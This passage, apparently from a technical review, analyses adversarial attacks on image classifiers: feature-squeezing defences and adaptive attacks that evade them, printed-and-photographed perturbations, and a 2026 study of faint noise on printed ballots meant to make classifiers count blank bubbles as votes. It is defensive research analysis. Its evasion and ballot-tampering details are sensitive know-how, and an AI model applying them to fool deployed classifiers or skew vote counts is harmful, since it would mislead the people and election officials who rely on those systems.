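Feature squeezing, a defence by Xu and colleagues, deliberately removes much more detail than saving does. It passes the image through simple filters and compares the network's outputs with and without them. One filter reduces the bit depth. To keep $i$ bits, it multiplies each value by $2^i - 1$, rounds, and divides by the same number. One bit leaves only black and white, and four bits leave 16 levels per colour, spaced 17 original levels apart. Another filter, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it.

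They attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, using attacks that took no account of the filters. The table gives the accuracy on the attacked images. The three Carlini and Wagner attacks targeted the class that follows the true one in the list.

| Attack | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, 1 bit | MNIST, 3 × 3 median | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, 4 bits | ImageNet, 2 × 2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
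| FGSM | 54% | 92% | 59% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| Basic iterative method | 9% | 87% | 14% | 0% | 4% | 28% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 100% | 43% | 0% | 66% | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0% | 83% | 51% | 10% | 84% | 81% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 38% | 85% |

The filters lowered accuracy only slightly on unperturbed images. Reducing digit images to one-bit depth lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.33%, and applying median smoothing to photographs lowered it from 69.70% to 65.40%.

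The two filters suit different attacks because the attacks differ in how many pixels they change and by how much. The L0 attack changed about 5% of a digit's pixels, but by almost their full range, which pushed them across the cutoff between black and white. Reducing the images to one-bit depth therefore restored none of them. Median smoothing works better because it replaces each pixel with the median of its window, which is black when one pixel is white and eight are black. FGSM changed more than half of each digit's pixels by up to 0.3, but a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 can't cross the cutoff at 0.5. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or white, so one-bit depth removes most of the perturbation.

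Median smoothing is less effective against a dense perturbation. Suppose FGSM has moved every pixel in a flat grey area up or down by $\varepsilon$. The median of a nine-pixel window then also moves by $\varepsilon$, in the direction that most of its pixels moved. If neighbouring signs are unrelated, the perturbation keeps 27% of its effect on a linear loss, and it keeps more if it varies smoothly.

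Reducing the bit depth is also less effective on photographs, whose pixel values can lie at any distance from a cutoff. In the ImageNet test, FGSM moved each value by two levels. With cutoffs 17 levels apart, about two values in 17 cross a cutoff, and each of those jumps by 17 levels, so the filter leaves the average change at two levels.

Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack did much worse than the basic iterative method, and density doesn't explain why, since both changed most of the pixels. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and the iterative method survive because their perturbations are larger. This fits FGSM but not the iterative method, whose perturbations on CIFAR-10 were smaller than Carlini and Wagner's in both the L-infinity norm (0.008 and 0.012) and the L2 norm (0.37 and 0.45). Yet after the 4-bit filter, accuracy was 29% on the iterative method's images and 69% on Carlini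 and Wagner's. A more likely reason is that the iterative method keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, while Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches its target. But the iterative method was untargeted and Carlini and Wagner's attack was targeted, which could also account for some of the difference.

#### Detecting an attack

The complete defence rejects an image if filtering it changes the network's probabilities too much. For each of several filters, Xu and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after filtering, which gives a score between 0 and 2, and they use the highest score. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for tuning exceed it. The best combinations of filters detected 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet.

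FGSM was the hardest attack to detect on colour images. The detector caught only 21% of successful FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, compared with at least 98% for Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. A defender who tested only the newer, more sophisticated attacks would miss this weakness.

#### Attacks that anticipate the filter

An attacker who knows about the filters can include them in the optimisation. Xu and colleagues describe an attack by He and colleagues (2017) that adds a term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, penalising differences between the network's outputs with and without the filters. Bit-depth reduction has no useful gradient, so the attack starts from several random points in the hope that one of the resulting images will still fool the network after the reduction. He and colleagues reported success on every image against an early version of the detector.

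Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST against a stricter detector, with a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack still succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 44% and 24% for two choices of target label. The defence is therefore much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. However, the perturbations were large, with an average L-infinity norm of 0.79 or more, and some of the digits were no longer recognisable.

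When Xu and colleagues limited the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the attack success rate fell to 1% or less. This probably overstates the defence's strength, because they clipped the finished perturbations instead of searching for new ones within the limit. In Shirian and Vadaei's experiments with capped L1 attacks, clipping afterwards missed many successes that a search under the same cap could find.

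Xu and colleagues also varied the black-and-white cutoff at random, which reduced the untargeted success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised against three cutoffs at once raised the rate to about 47%, with even larger perturbations.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether L-infinity perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They printed original and adversarial images side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in normal indoor light. Software used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the photographs, and Inception v3 then classified the results. The team tested FGSM, the basic iterative method and the least-likely-class method without adapting any of them to printing. They ran each attack at four budgets, with 102 randomly chosen images for each combination.

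The main measure in "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" is the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

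One-step perturbations survived best at every budget, but the destruction rate leaves out images on which the attack had already failed before printing. Comparing accuracy on photographs of the adversarial images with accuracy on photographs of the originals includes those images. At 16/255, FGSM lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points (from 79.8% to 36.4%), the basic iterative method by 24 and the least-likely-class method by 11. At 8/255, FGSM and the basic iterative method each lowered it by about 22 points, so FGSM's advantage was clear only at the largest budget. Each test used about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

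In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only images on which the attack had produced a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence. At 16/255, FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, but the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0%. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle pixel adjustments, which are then lost when the image is photographed. High confidence before printing therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will still work after the image is printed and photographed.

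All three attacks had the same L-infinity limit, so it can't explain these differences. A larger L2 norm may explain part of FGSM's advantage, as in the transfer experiments.

To find out which part of the process makes adversarial examples fail, Kurakin and colleagues applied artificial changes to 1,000 images perturbed with a budget of 16/255. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the successful FGSM and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks. This makes sense because changing the contrast scales the whole perturbation and keeps its signs, while blur averages neighbouring changes, which may cancel. FGSM was again the most robust. Xu and colleagues note that even JPEG compression at a quality of 10 out of 100 destroyed at most 30% of the successful FGSM examples.

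### Printed ballots

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) compares printed attacks made under several norms. Many US voters fill in a bubble next to a candidate's name, and a classifier could decide whether each bubble is blank or filled. In the attack, someone who controls a ballot printer adds faint noise to the blank bubble of the candidate they favor, so that the classifier counts it as a vote. If the voter marks the other candidate, the ballot appears to contain two votes, and officials may discard it.

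They derive a formula for the share of ballots the attacker has to alter. In a race with 100,000 voters, no blank votes and an expected result of 51% to 49%, altering about 4.9% of the ballots would give the trailing candidate a 95% chance of winning. The formula assumes that the noise fools the classifier every time, so the threat depends on how well perturbations survive printing. None of the models they tested is used in US elections.

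#### Models, attacks and procedure

The four models were a linear support vector machine (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and a transformer (CaiT). They classified greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels. The attacker had full access to the models. Kamal and colleagues consider this realistic because US standards bar manufacturers from keeping voting equipment specifications proprietary.

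Three of the six attacks were versions of Auto-PGD, with L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits. The other three were versions of PGD that limited the number of changed pixels. One had no other limit, another also had an L-infinity limit, and the third, the σ-map attack, allowed larger changes where the image varied more.

Kamal and colleagues altered 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles for each combination of model, attack and budget. With six budgets per attack, this came to 144,000 examples, which they printed on a laser printer with up to 96 per sheet. They scanned the sheets and used software to align them and cut out the bubbles. A neural network trained on digital and scanned bubbles then removed noise from each image before classification.

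#### Results before and after printing

The table gives accuracy before and after printing, at budgets based on the judgement of six experts.

| Attack and budget | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 50.0% → 58.3% | 0.0% → 100% | 0.0% → 100% | 50.0% → 54.0% |
| L2, 2 | 50.0% → 55.2% | 0.0% → 94.6% | 0.0% → 98.9% | 49.8% → 50.3% |
| L1, 20 | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0.0% → 97.1% | 49.9% → 50.1% |
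| L0, 1 pixel | 100% → 100% | 88.9% → 100% | 99.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| L0, 20 pixels, with L-infinity 64/255 | 100% → 96.0% | 53.7% → 100% | 50.0% → 100% | 99.7% → 91.9% |
| L0 with σ-map, 1 pixel | 100% → 100% | 50.0% → 99.9% | 55.8% → 97.5% | 93.0% → 96.3% |
| No attack, after printing | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

An accuracy near 50% often means the attack fooled the model on every blank bubble but no filled ones. An attacker who only wants blank bubbles to count as votes has then succeeded completely.

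Printing changed the ranking of the attacks. The L-infinity attack fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on every digital image but on none of the printed ones. The L1 attack left the lowest accuracy on three of the four models after printing, but its advantage was large only on VGG-16. This is weaker support than it sounds for Kamal and colleagues' conclusion that L1 is the most effective attack on paper. On CaiT, the L1 and L2 results differ by 0.2 percentage points. On ResNet-20, the L1 attack had practically no effect, with accuracy at 97.1%, almost the same as on unaltered printed bubbles.

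Kamal and colleagues also measured how closely the printed perturbations matched the digital ones, but attacks with a closer match were not more successful. For the one-pixel attack, the root-mean-square difference was 0.054, or about 14 levels. Changing one pixel out of 2,000 can account for at most 0.022, so most of the difference must be noise from printing and scanning. This noise is nearly as large as the L-infinity budget of 16 levels. An L1 attack can make larger changes to fewer pixels, and these may stand out better from the noise and survive the denoising network. They did not test this explanation.

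#### How the panel set the budgets

The six experts, all specialists in US election security, looked at printed examples for each model and chose a noise level they considered imperceptible for each attack. Kamal and colleagues pooled the answers for all four models and used the most common answer, which was 16/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 20 for L1.

These budgets are not equally strict. Of the 24 answers for L2, 21 were at least 2, but only 11 of the 24 for L1 were at least 20. Kamal and colleagues defend their choice by saying the average answers were higher than the most common ones, but the average for L1 was only 12.25. The comparison therefore favours the L1 attack. For CaiT, no expert chose more than 8/255 for L-infinity or 4 for L1, but the experiment used twice that L-infinity level and five times that L1 level.

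At budgets the experts accepted for CaiT, the L2 attack was the strongest. Accuracy after printing was 97.0% with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 74.6% with an L1 budget of 4, and 50.3% with an L2 budget of 2, which four of the six experts accepted. On VGG-16, the median choice of L1 budget was 8, which left accuracy at 94.4%, almost the same as the 94.6% under the L2 attack. L1 attacks thus appear stronger largely because the same budget was used for all the models.

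The L0 attack's poor results also depend on the panel, which most often chose a single pixel. When the L0 attack changed 200 pixels, it reduced printed accuracy to about 50% on all four models. With a budget of 64/255, the L-infinity attack reduced printed accuracy to 61% or less on every model. Attacks under any of these norms can therefore survive printing if the attacker accepts more visible noise.

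The results apply to small greyscale bubbles on white paper, with one printer, one scanner and one denoising network. They don't show which norm would work best on colour photographs, where texture can hide noise. The panel was small and its members often disagreed, with L2 choices for the SVM ranging from 1 to 5. They were looking for noise and could compare examples of increasing strength, while a voter sees one ballot and is probably thinking about the candidates. The panel's levels are a reasonable starting point for further tests with ballots, but they don't establish what voters would notice or what would be imperceptible in a photograph.
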